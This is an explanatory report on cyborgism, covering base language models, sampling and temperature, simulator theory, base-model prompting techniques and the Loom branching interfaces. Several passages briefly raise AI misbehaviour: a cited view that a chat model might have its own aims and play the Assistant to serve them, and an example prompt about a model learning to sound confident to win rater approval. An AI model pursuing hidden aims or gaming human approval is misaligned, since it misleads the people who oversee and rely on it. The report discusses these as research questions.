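# Cyborgism and research workflows built on base language models

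## What a base model is, and what cyborgism proposes

Cyborgism is a way of working with a language model in which a person steers the model's text closely, often paragraph by paragraph, instead of handing over a whole task. Its proponents set it out in 2023 as a plan for AI alignment research, which tries to make advanced AI systems safe. They wanted to use base models, which have learned to predict text and have had no further training. Most people have never used one, because ChatGPT and its rivals run on chat models. Companies make these by training a base model further until it answers as an assistant, and much of the case for cyborgism depends on what that further training removes.

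### Next-token prediction

A language model takes in a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages break into more tokens. For example, in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

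The model gets its probabilities from pretraining. Developers run enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, through the network. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then checks which token followed. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used to study how predictable English is. One player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece, and after each wrong guess the other player supplies the right answer.

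The penalty for a guess, known as the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave that token 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If it gave only 0.08, the loss is 2.53. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. The loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to what people actually wrote, regardless of whether that text was true or helpful.

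Predicting text well still requires a great deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model needs to know how to do long multiplication to continue that text correctly, and it needs to know the rules of chess to continue many different chess games.

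During pretraining, the network always receives the real text up to the current position, never its own earlier guesses, so a guess doesn't affect the text it receives next. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing in an earlier draft of the textbook. It matters for the theory of simulators discussed below.

### Sampling and temperature

A program generates text by running the predictor in a loop. The textbook's example starts from the context "So long and thanks for" and limits the vocabulary to four tokens to simplify the arithmetic. The network gives each token a raw score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, in this case 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.44 selects "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 selects "the", and so on.

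Suppose the draw yields "all". The program adds that word to the context and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". Jurafsky and Martin put the new probabilities at 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". The program draws another token and repeats the process until it reaches a length limit or the network produces an end-of-text marker. The resulting text is called a completion.

Even in this toy case, runs diverge quickly. The most likely opening, "all the", has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, so about two-thirds of runs differ from it within the first two tokens. Each new token becomes part of the context, so an early chance difference affects all the text generated after it.

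The user can widen or narrow the spread of the draws with a setting called temperature, written τ. The program divides every score *u* by τ before the softmax, so that the probability of token *i* is

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work out the effect on the same four tokens:

| Next token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
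|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

This pattern follows from the formula, in which the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores divided by τ. The scores of "all" and "that" differ by 1.7, so at a temperature of 1 "all" is about 5.5 times as likely as "that". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 30. At a temperature of 10 the ratio falls to 1.2, so the scores hardly affect which of the two is chosen.

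A program that always takes the most likely token gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling directly from the probabilities can derail a sentence, because the vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each very unlikely, but together likely enough that one turns up every so often. A temperature somewhat below 1 makes this rarer.

Cyborgists find the randomness useful because a person who generates ten continuations to keep the best one needs them to differ. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible continuations of a text as a tree, and ordinary sampling as a single path through it. The paper points out that a suitable interface lets a user go back to an earlier fork and follow another branch. Loom, the cyborgists' best-known tool, provides such an interface.

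### What post-training adds

A base model has no built-in tendency to answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. A user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When a user asked for a French translation of "The small dog", the model produced "The small dog crossed the road."

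As predictions these are perfectly reasonable. A page that opens with a request to explain something to a small child could easily be a list of such requests, and the next item on the list is then a good guess. Nicholas Kees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, the post that launched the agenda, make the general point: a document that starts with a question can go on in many ways, and the best possible answer is only a small fraction of them. (Janus is a pseudonym.)

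A chat model treats the same words as a request. In Bunescu's lecture slides, *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, the answer to the moon-landing prompt begins "Some people went". *A hitchhiker's guide into LLM post-training* gives an example in which the user asks for the capital city of the U.S. but omits the question mark. The base model adds the question mark and continues the text, while the tuned model replies "Washington, D.C."

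Post-training is the name for everything that turns the first kind of model into the second. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages:

1. Instruction tuning continues the next-token training, but on a special collection of instructions paired with good responses. It costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs.
2. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a human or another model has marked as better. In one such pair, on whether garlic helps with colds, the better answer is that it can help but may make you stink, and the worse one talks it up as perhaps one of the best natural antibiotics. Training makes responses of the better kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, is the best-known method.
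3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains the model on problems with several steps and a checkable answer, such as mathematics or logic puzzles.

The two kinds of model differ more in default behaviour than in knowledge. A base model will answer a question if the context makes an answer the most likely continuation. Given "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", it should put a high probability on "Charles", and then on "Darwin", because its training text contains many lists of questions with answers. Before post-training became routine, developers built rudimentary assistants this way. Marks and colleagues describe one from 2021 that used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully.

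Shanahan and colleagues accept that companies need post-training, since an untuned model is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text, but add that post-training can reduce a model's creativity. Experiments are needed to determine how large that loss is and whether it matters for real work.

### Simulators and simulacra

The same base model will continue a sermon, a ransom note or a match report in the style of each. Older writing on AI safety typically described three types of AI: the agent, which pursues a built-in goal; the genie, which carries out an order and waits for the next; and the oracle, which answers questions. In a 2022 post titled "Simulators", janus argued that GPT models fit none of these types and proposed a new one, the simulator.

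Kees and janus define a simulator as a model that predicts how a system's state will evolve, updates the state by sampling from that prediction, and repeats. For a language model, the state is the text so far. A simulacrum is whatever appears in the text as this process runs. It is often a character, but it can also be a crowd, an internet forum or a computer program printing its results.

Janus explains the distinction by analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern a person taking an exam, but if the person fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not learned the material. Janus limits the analogy because a GPT model, unlike the laws of physics, stores a vast amount of knowledge. Still, janus argues that goals are better ascribed to the characters in the text than to the model, and that one character's performance is a poor measure of the model's abilities, since the same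 model may write a dull student in one completion and a brilliant one in the next.

The opening of a story can be enough to produce such characters, as an example from Marks and colleagues shows. They gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models, an opening in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. In the model's continuation, David faces a dilemma and writes a lukewarm reference. He acts on his wish for the job, but there is no reason to think the model shares that wish.

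Shanahan and colleagues set out the idea in a scholarly paper, crediting janus. They define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling loop and a user interface, and say it has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object does not settle on one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and many objects remain possible until the end. A user can check this by asking for the object and then regenerating the reply, which sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. This could not happen with a human player who had picked an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden notepad would fix the problem, since the system could write an object down at the start. They think of characters in the same way, with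 the text so far leaving a range of characters possible and each new sentence narrowing it.

The claim that the simulator itself wants nothing rests mostly on the training procedure. During pretraining, the network's predictions never affect the text that follows, so training does not reward it for making a worse prediction now to get easier text later. Kees and janus therefore argue that a base model does not steer the text, although they allow that it may do some computation now that helps it predict later tokens. This argument concerns incentives and does not show what happens inside any particular network. Shanahan and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing behaviour and take no position on whether a network contains explicit representations of its characters.

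The idea has lasted into the era of chat models in a modified form. Marks and colleagues, who list janus among their predecessors and claim no originality, hold that post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from the many a model can play, and refines it. This would explain some odd behaviour, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would, when asked why humans crave sugar.

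They are unsure how complete the account is. At one extreme, the model only runs the Assistant, the way a simulation runs a simulated person. At the other, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. This uncertainty matters more for chat models than for base models, because base models haven't had the later training that rewards a model for the outcomes of its own text.

### The proposal

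Connor Leahy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, coined the word "cyborgism", and Kees and janus turned it into a research agenda in their 2023 post, to which janus added an appendix on working with GPT-3. They use "cyborg" to mean a person and a model thinking together, where both supply thoughts but only the person's preferences decide where the thinking goes. They oppose building AI research assistants that act as autonomous agents, and in particular OpenAI's then-recent alignment plan, in which AI systems would do more and more of the research while humans mainly supervised. They object that an agent brings its own preferences into the work, where the human cannot see them. They would instead leave the simulator as it is and have the human provide the goals.

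Cyborgism requires only a keyboard and access to a model, though the word suggests implants. The post lists brain recordings and eye-tracking among later steps that Kees and janus label "extremely speculative". They want the human operator to be skilled, with specialised tools, a deep feel for how the model behaves, and some ability to predict what it will do next. They compare prompting to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball always obeys physics, but the further it rolls, the harder it is to predict where it will stop, so the operator needs to intervene often. They contrast this with a genie, where the person states a wish and the system does the rest.

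This definition depends more on whether the human steers than on the type of model. Someone who corrects a chat model line by line may therefore be closer to a cyborg than someone who accepts every paragraph a base model produces. Kees and janus prefer base models because they expect a tuned model to bias the text towards its own preferences. However, they have no test for whether the human is in control in a given session. They admit that their intuitions about agency are not yet formal, and that cyborgists could end up building systems in which the human is not the source of agency.

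## How to prompt a model that only continues text

To get something useful from a base model, a user writes the beginning of a document that would naturally go on to contain it. To get a summary, for example, the user could paste in the article and add the heading "Summary". Users of OpenAI's GPT-3 developed this technique in 2020 and 2021, mostly on blogs and social media. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) was an early attempt to describe it formally.

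### Gwern's experiments

Reynolds and McDonell call the work of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, the most comprehensive survey of what GPT-3 could do. Gwern got access in June 2020 and used it for poems, parodies, puns and dialogues. He had needed to train GPT-2, the previous model, on a collection of poetry before it wrote passable verse, but GPT-3 did better with no extra training. He estimated that he had to read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, and about five from GPT-3 once the prompt was right. This rough estimate depends on one enthusiast's taste, but the gap is large.

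His main advice was to imagine that a person had already written the text you want, and to type its first few lines. For a simple summary, he introduced the passage by saying that his second grader had asked what it meant. When he tried to generate parodies, GPT-3 kept drifting into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface, until he wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody himself. He also warned against typos, since the model is likely to continue sloppy text with more sloppy text.

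Gwern set the temperature high, up to 1, for fiction and low for questions with a right answer. He usually left top-p at about 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Another setting, "best of", generates several completions and keeps the one with the highest total probability. Gwern found that it helped with tricky questions but often spoiled poetry, because a highly probable poem tends to be a repetitive loop or one the model has memorised. When he tried to get new versions of "Jabberwocky", he got chunks of Lewis Carroll's original at every setting.

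Gwern also argued that a good completion can prove that a model is capable of something, but a bad one can't prove that it isn't, because the prompt may be at fault. He cited the case of two critics who had collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. When another researcher put the questions to GPT-3 directly, it answered half of them correctly. The argument is sound, but it makes claims about hidden abilities hard to refute, since someone can always say that a better prompt exists. Gwern did make a testable claim when he predicted that no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, because the model receives text as tokens, which don't show how words are spelled.

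### Whether examples teach the model or only point to a task

OpenAI had tested GPT-3 with "few-shot" prompts, which contain a few solved examples of a task, and "zero-shot" prompts, which contain none. Scores rose with the number of examples, and many people concluded that GPT-3 was learning the task from them. Reynolds and McDonell proposed instead that examples mostly help the model locate a task it had already learned in training. Translation supports this view, because a handful of sentence pairs isn't enough to learn French from. If the model has already learned the task, a prompt that makes the task clear should work without examples.

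They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. Their "simple colon" prompt puts "French:" and the sentence on one line and ends with "English:" on the next. Their "master translator" prompt gives the French phrase, followed by a statement that a masterful translator flawlessly translates it. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

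| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scored 33.3, while OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 27.9. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1, and adding a single example lowered it by almost six points. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 had treated the single example as an earlier part of the same story and carried its meaning into the translation.

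On Babbage, the colon prompt with no examples scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten, though the master translator prompt scored above it. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples are higher than any in the table, at 36.4 and 38.3 for the models that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Babbage and Curie. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples, and their reruns with one example scored well below OpenAI's published figures, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its service or used settings they didn't know.

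Reynolds and McDonell also had to guess the sizes of the models. They matched Curie to 13 billion parameters, whereas Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, list it at 6.7 billion. The safest comparisons in the table are therefore between prompts run on the same model. Even these cover only one language pair in one direction, which Reynolds and McDonell call a single illustrative example.

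An average BLEU score also doesn't show how a prompt fails. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of worksheet-style blanks instead of a translation. Reynolds and McDonell expected that leaving out these cases would shrink or eliminate the gap in scores between prompts with zero and 64 examples, but they didn't check.

The experiment shows that format can matter as much as examples, but not that models never learn from examples. Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately, using 16 classification datasets, such as film reviews to be marked positive or negative, and three families of models, including the original GPT-3 models without instruction tuning. In one condition they gave the examples random labels, so that a model could recognise the kind of task but couldn't learn the right answers from the examples. In another they removed the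 instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that a model had to work out from the examples what each label meant.

With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples, but larger models and more examples brought no further gain. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. Reynolds and McDonell were therefore right that examples point to known tasks, but they underestimated what a large model can learn from them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that even this learning could be a subtler kind of recognition, in which the model matches a new pattern to something it learned in pretraining.

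Later work supports the split. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads push the output towards the set of possible labels, and mostly different heads push it towards the correct label.

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) analyze mathematically what examples can do when an instruction's wording is unfamiliar. In one of their cases, a speaker of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply", but the model has mostly seen the word in computer code, where it means "undo". Under their assumptions, enough examples outweigh the unfamiliar wording if the user uses it consistently. But no number of examples can identify a task that was absent from pretraining, so the user has to break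 such a task into familiar steps.

### Ways to specify a task

Reynolds and McDonell describe several prompting methods and advise combining them because redundancy helps. The simplest is direct specification, naming or describing the task, for example with the word "translate" or a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second grader. This method assumes that the model can already do the task and that the wording will reliably get it to do so.

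Demonstration, the few-shot method, suits tasks that are easier to show than to describe, such as filling in an unusual format. However, content from the examples can leak into the output, which is what spoiled the one-example translations. To prevent this, Reynolds and McDonell suggest using more examples, or surrounding them with text that makes clear they are separate cases.

Their third method, the "memetic proxy", uses a well-known character or situation to stand for a long list of requirements. A user can put a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, whose names imply outlooks that would take paragraphs to describe. A situation can also help when a user wants a discussion partner who is thorough, explains things simply and points out mistakes. Listing these wishes as orders may set up a comic scene in which the other speaker finds fault with everything and grows increasingly exasperated.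 A conversation between a teacher and a student already implies the right behaviour and is more likely to keep it stable.

The last method is to rule out unwanted continuations. A base model's probabilities cover every plausible author of the prompt, so any reading the user leaves open will turn up in some of the completions. Reynolds and McDonell illustrate this with the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is a second French sentence. Adding a line break after the French sentence makes English more likely, but a passage to be translated can run over several lines. Writing "this French sentence" in the instruction and putting the sentence in quotation marks also helps, though a French passage may contain quoted speech. Ending the prompt with the label "English:" works best, because almost nothing except a translation could sensibly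 follow it.

### From a poor prompt to a better one

Reynolds and McDonell also tried a research question: "What should humankind do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned?" A bare question is a poor prompt because it leaves too many continuations open, so they put it into a short story with blanks for GPT-3 to fill in. The story was about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer, alive or dead, real or fictional. GPT-3 wrote that the expert must have thought a lot about AI and its alignment, and then named Elon Musk. The story had controlled the form of the text, but the name was just one that often appears near the topic. A user steering closely would have replaced it with a better one.

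In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) instead used the start of a research paper as the prompt. They gave the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The model began by writing that no single solution exists. This is a reasonable prediction, because nobody had solved the problem and a paper with that title would probably discuss what a solution might involve. When they added "ARC Technical Report:" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, the model wrote that the paper would give a full solution.

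Hubinger and colleagues say this at least seems to be a real attempt, but the passage they print only introduces "a set of principles and strategies" without giving any. They also tried some of these prompts on davinci, the base model. At a temperature of zero, it mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text, though it too seemed to treat the first title as an empty promise.

The second prompt still has a fault, which is that it stops at the introduction, where reports make promises. A better prompt stops where the useful content is due, and asks for something smaller than a full solution. A researcher looking for weaknesses in one alignment method might write this:

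```
Review of "Training AI systems on human approval"

The proposal is to reward a model whenever a human rater approves of its answer. I see four ways it could fail, and each can be tested on current models.

1. Raters reward answers that look right. On questions they cannot
check, the model would learn to sound confident. Test: show raters
code with hidden bugs, and compare their approval with what happens
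when the code runs.

2.
```

This invented prompt names the task and imitates the way a critical reviewer writes. Its first item shows the length and form of an answer, including a test. After the "2.", the model is very likely to write another objection. The researcher could sample ten continuations at a fairly high temperature, keep the best and go on to item 3. The researcher has to supply one good objection first, and still has to judge whether the others are any good.

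### Where the craft fails

Prompting gives a user a lot of control over what kind of text comes next, but much less over whether it is correct. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a prompt can only establish that certain words appeared somewhere, not that they are true. Their example is a "definitive" alignment textbook with endorsements, which might be a real breakthrough or an April Fools' joke. A user can add independent reviews and news reports to make the serious explanation more likely, but this takes a lot of writing, and the reviews and reports could be faked too.

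Getting the model to produce work that goes beyond what people have already done is even harder. If no living author could plausibly have written the document, the model's best prediction is a text that falls short of such work. Hubinger and colleagues considered prompting for research from the future, but in their informal trials GPT-3.5 kept writing as if from the present.

Base models can also fail on small problems. Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x*x and asked for f(f(3)), adding a line about splitting the problem into steps, an early form of a technique that later became common. GPT-3 laid out its working neatly but answered 27 instead of 81. In a long completion, one mistake can also ruin everything after it.

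Prompts can make a base model behave somewhat more like an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt improved scores on alignment tests and reduced toxic output, though its effect was modest compared with the overall goal.

Better sampling also recovers some hidden ability. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used a method that favours completions with a high probability as a whole, whereas a low temperature only favours likely tokens one at a time. They report that it matched, and sometimes beat, a leading form of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no further training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests the same method on three base models and finds a smaller benefit. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, it raised accuracy by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling, but the models trained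 with reinforcement learning were still about 8 to 12 points ahead. That test used one configuration and capped answer length, so other settings might do better, but it suggests that better sampling doesn't fully replace post-training.

Companies had a practical reason to prefer post-training, since few customers want to learn how to phrase a request as a document for the model to continue. *Base Models vs Post-Training* describes telling a base model that it was a physics professor whose student had asked a question. This worked well, but OpenAI built its instruct models, the forerunners of ChatGPT, so that users would not have to write such set-ups.

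Chat models have made it mostly unnecessary to disguise a request as a document for the model to continue. A user can ask for a translation without adding labels and quotation marks or describing a masterful translator, and can ask for a thorough explanation without inventing a lesson to contain it. Users no longer need examples just to show which common task they have in mind, but examples still help with an unusual format or a private set of labels. Someone working with a base model still needs all of these techniques. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows that even the base version of Ministral 3, a recent small open-weight model, treats a question as text to continue.

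## Loom and other interfaces that branch

Loom, a program that janus built around the start of 2021, keeps every sampled continuation of a prompt in a tree and lets the user continue from any point in it. An ordinary document holds one version at a time, so it is hard to use for storing continuations when a person samples ten, finds several worth pursuing, and samples ten more from each.

### From AI Dungeon to Loom

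Janus first worked with GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, the text-adventure game. According to an account quoted in the blog post *Multiverse Writing*, the game had memory and summary features that helped with long stories, but it saved only one history per adventure. Players who retried or edited a move lost the earlier version. They could keep it by duplicating the adventure first, but nothing showed that the copies had forked from the same point, and a few forks were enough to cause confusion.

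Janus tried saving the alternatives in linked Google Docs, but the documents multiplied too quickly. Janus then pasted the alternatives into a tree on a drawing canvas, but resuming a story from another branch still meant copying text from several places. Janus wanted, in order of priority, to generate a batch of completions and see them side by side, to save branches automatically in a tree that was easy to navigate, and to edit the whole prompt like a single document. A homemade web app did the first and last of these. It used an automated browser to play many AI Dungeon games in parallel and displayed up to a dozen completions of the same prompt.

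The name came from one of these stories, in which a character interrupted a fight to explain that reality was woven on a "Loom of Time". Janus forked the story and had another character ask for more, and one of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for the device that described its interface. Such scenes look uncanny to a reader who sees only the finished path. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reprints a similar scene, in which Harry Potter works out how a machine is generating his world, and calls it a "rigged demo" because a person had chosen among the completions along the way.

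Janus then got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and built Loom on top of it. The code's public page dates from 12 February 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) set out the ideas behind the interface in a workshop paper, *Multiversal views on language models*.

### How the tree works

A node in Loom holds a segment of text. Loom's *glossary / ontology* defines a node's children as direct continuations of it, and siblings as different continuations of the same parent. The previous section's invented review of an alignment method, which stopped at "2." so that the model would write a second objection, could be the root of a tree. If a researcher generates three children and then continues from the first, the tree might look like this:

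```
Root   Review of "Training AI systems on human approval" [...] 2.
├── A    Raters get tired, and approve of short answers. [...] 3.
│   ├── A1   The model could learn which raters are lenient. [...]
│   └── A2   Raters see one answer at a time. [...]
├── B    Raters disagree with each other. [...]
└── C    Approval comes too late to stop a harmful action. [...]
```

To generate A1, Loom joins the text of the root to the text of A and sends the result to the model as a prompt. B and C are not in the prompt, so they have no effect on A1. This keeps a bad idea in one branch from spreading to another, but it also means that A1 could repeat the objection in B and only the researcher would notice.

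When a completion starts well but then drifts, the researcher can branch from the middle of it. Loom splits the completion into a parent node, which holds the good opening, and a child node, which holds the rest. New completions become siblings of that child. The researcher can also reverse a split by merging a node with its parent or its children.

Editing needs more care because each node may belong to many paths. If the researcher rewrites a sentence in A, A1 and A2 will follow a sentence that the model wasn't given when it generated them. Loom therefore has a command that saves an edit as a new sibling and leaves the old version in place with everything below it.

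Loom has two main views, according to the feature list on its GitHub page (socketteer's *loom*). The reading view shows one path as continuous text, with a bar for navigating the tree. The tree view shows the nodes as a map, where the user can edit them, move them to another parent or collapse whole regions. The user can also "hoist" a node, which temporarily makes it the top of the map. Janus's largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch about 300, so hiding most of a tree is often the only way to work on it.

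According to the glossary, a prompt includes only the last 6,000 characters of a path, roughly a thousand English words. The reading view still displays the full text, so a user can see a character's introduction when the model no longer receives it. To address this, Loom has a hidden memory where the user can write facts for the model that don't appear in the story. The memory can differ from node to node, which matters when a character has died in one branch and is alive in another.

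### Displaying the probabilities

A completion shows the sampled tokens but not how likely the alternatives were. In Loom, a user can select a token in the text, step through the alternatives and swap one in. This lets the user find places where a small change could have led to a different text, without generating dozens of completions.

A panel called the "block multiverse" extends this to several tokens. It draws possible next tokens as blocks sized by probability, and divides each block among the tokens that could follow. In the earlier example "So long and thanks for", the word "all" had a probability of 0.44, and "the" had a probability of 0.77 after "all". The path "all the" would fill about 34% of the display. Clicking on "all" makes its block fill the panel, so "the" takes up 77% of it. The project page calls this zoom "renormalize" because the program rescales the probabilities inside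 the block to add up to 1. The user can also type a real continuation, and the panel colours its blocks black to show how likely each step was.

The same probabilities can decide where a tree should branch. Reynolds and McDonell propose adaptive branching. At each position, the program draws distinct tokens from the model's distribution until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, then opens one branch for each token drawn. By comparison, opening three branches at regular intervals would produce 59,049 endings after ten rounds, and many of the branches would be wasted because only one token makes sense at some points.

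Suppose the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.9. If the program draws them in that order, the running total goes from 0.55 to 0.80 to 0.92, passing the threshold, and three branches open. The program draws at random, so the order can vary. If it drew the 0.05 token before the 0.12 token, the total after three tokens would be 0.85, and a fourth branch would open. If one token has a probability of 0.99, drawing it passes the threshold and the text continues along a single line.

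Temperature also affects the number of branches. With the earlier four-word vocabulary and the same threshold, taking the most likely words first opens three branches at a temperature of 1, two at 0.5 and one at 0.1.

This method branches where the next word is uncertain, which isn't always where the choice of word affects the meaning. A model might divide its probability evenly between "said" and "replied" and then produce the same story in both branches. A rare word that would have changed the plot may lie in the last tenth of the distribution and never get a branch.

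### The case for multiverses

Reynolds and McDonell think a branching interface helps people explore both what could happen next in a text and what the existing text could mean, since a passage often supports several readings that its author hasn't noticed. If a story says that a woman burned the letter before anyone could read it, she might turn out to have written the letter in some continuations and stolen it in others. Someone who reads ten of them learns that the passage is ambiguous, and can then clarify it or leave it ambiguous on purpose.

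Janus's essay "Language models are multiverse generators" compares a language model to the laws of physics in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. The forum post linking to the essay describes this as an analogy and a "playful metaphysical frame" that partly inspired Loom.

One reader found the framing natural and Loom interesting, but suspected that the essay was compelling mainly because people are good at reading meaning into text. Many systems have a large number of possible next steps. The reader suggested that replacing the language model with the chess engine Stockfish or a program that solves poker hands would hardly change the essay's argument, though it would seem much less beautiful.

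The objection is right about the physics, since a branching future is common to all these systems and gives no special insight into language models. But this hardly weakens the case for the interface, because trees of moves are useful to chess players too. A chess engine can score each line of play by how likely it is to win, so the player doesn't have to examine them all. Stories have no agreed score, which is why Loom leaves the reading and choosing to a person. *Narrative Studio* (2025), a later tree interface for stories, automates part of the search for promising branches using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. This saves reading, but someone first has to decide what makes a branch promising.

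Reynolds and McDonell offer what they call early insights into how well the interface works, based on developing and testing it. These impressions can't separate the benefit of branching from the appeal of GPT-3 itself, which few people had used at the time.

The paper's warning about design may be more useful. If an interface makes it easy to generate text but hard to edit it, users become passive and let the model do the writing. This would defeat the purpose of cyborgism, which depends on the person steering. In Loom, generating new children ("g") and opening the text for editing ("e") each take one keypress, but writing a good sentence still takes far more effort than asking for five more completions.

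### Later looms

The original Loom is a desktop application written in Python. Its project page calls it unstable and poorly documented, and installing it takes several command-line steps. Most later looms keep the tree and try to make it easier to use.

The best documented of these interfaces is the *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, which adds branching to a popular note-taking program. Pressing Ctrl and the space bar anywhere in a note generates a set number of continuations from the cursor. The tree appears in a sidebar, and another pane shows the full text of the current node next to its siblings, which makes them easier to compare than on a map. The plugin works with models from several companies.

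Its developer, celeste, released it in May 2023. By early 2026 it had had 59 versions and about 6,300 downloads, including nine in the latest week recorded on system3.md's *Loom* page. Looms have evidently remained tools for enthusiasts.

Another version runs in a web browser and works with any service that follows OpenAI's older text completion format. Its developer found that nearly every such service accepts slightly different settings, so the user can enter them separately for each model. In deepfates's *textile*, formerly called loompad, the user reads one path at a time and sees the rest of the tree in a miniature map. The original Loom now also supports models that run on the user's own computer.

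A tree made in one Loom interface may not open in another, so OpenLoom's *Standard for Loom Interfaces* proposes a common format for nodes and trees.

### Tests of branching with chat models

Academic researchers have mostly added branches to chat. In ChatGPTree, a prototype from *ChatGraPhT* (2025), a user can return to any of the chatbot's replies and start a new line of conversation by writing a different follow-up. Branches in such systems usually begin with a new question from the user, but Loom can create one just by sampling again from the same prompt.

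Some evidence suggests that separate branches improve a chat model's answers. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) compared branched and linear conversations in 30 programming scenarios. Answers improved with branching in 20 scenarios, showed no measurable change in nine and got slightly worse in one. The gains were modest, at 4.6% for focus and 6.8% for awareness of context. Branching helped when the user had explored incompatible designs, such as building a program as one unit or as many small services. When side topics were unrelated to the main task, GPT-4 tended to ignore them anyway.

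The branched conversations were also 58% shorter, at 13 messages instead of 31, but only because the researchers had deliberately put 18 distracting messages into the linear version. The experiment supports keeping rejected ideas out of the prompt, as Loom does, but it measured the model's answers, not whether people work better with a branching interface.

The most realistic test of a branching interface is the field study in *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first interviewed eight heavy users of chat models, seven of whom had struggled to try an alternative without losing their context or cluttering the conversation. One said that copying everything into a new chat took about five minutes each time. The researchers then built CanvasConvo, which shows the same conversation as an ordinary chat and as a map of branches, and 24 people used it for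 their own work over five days.

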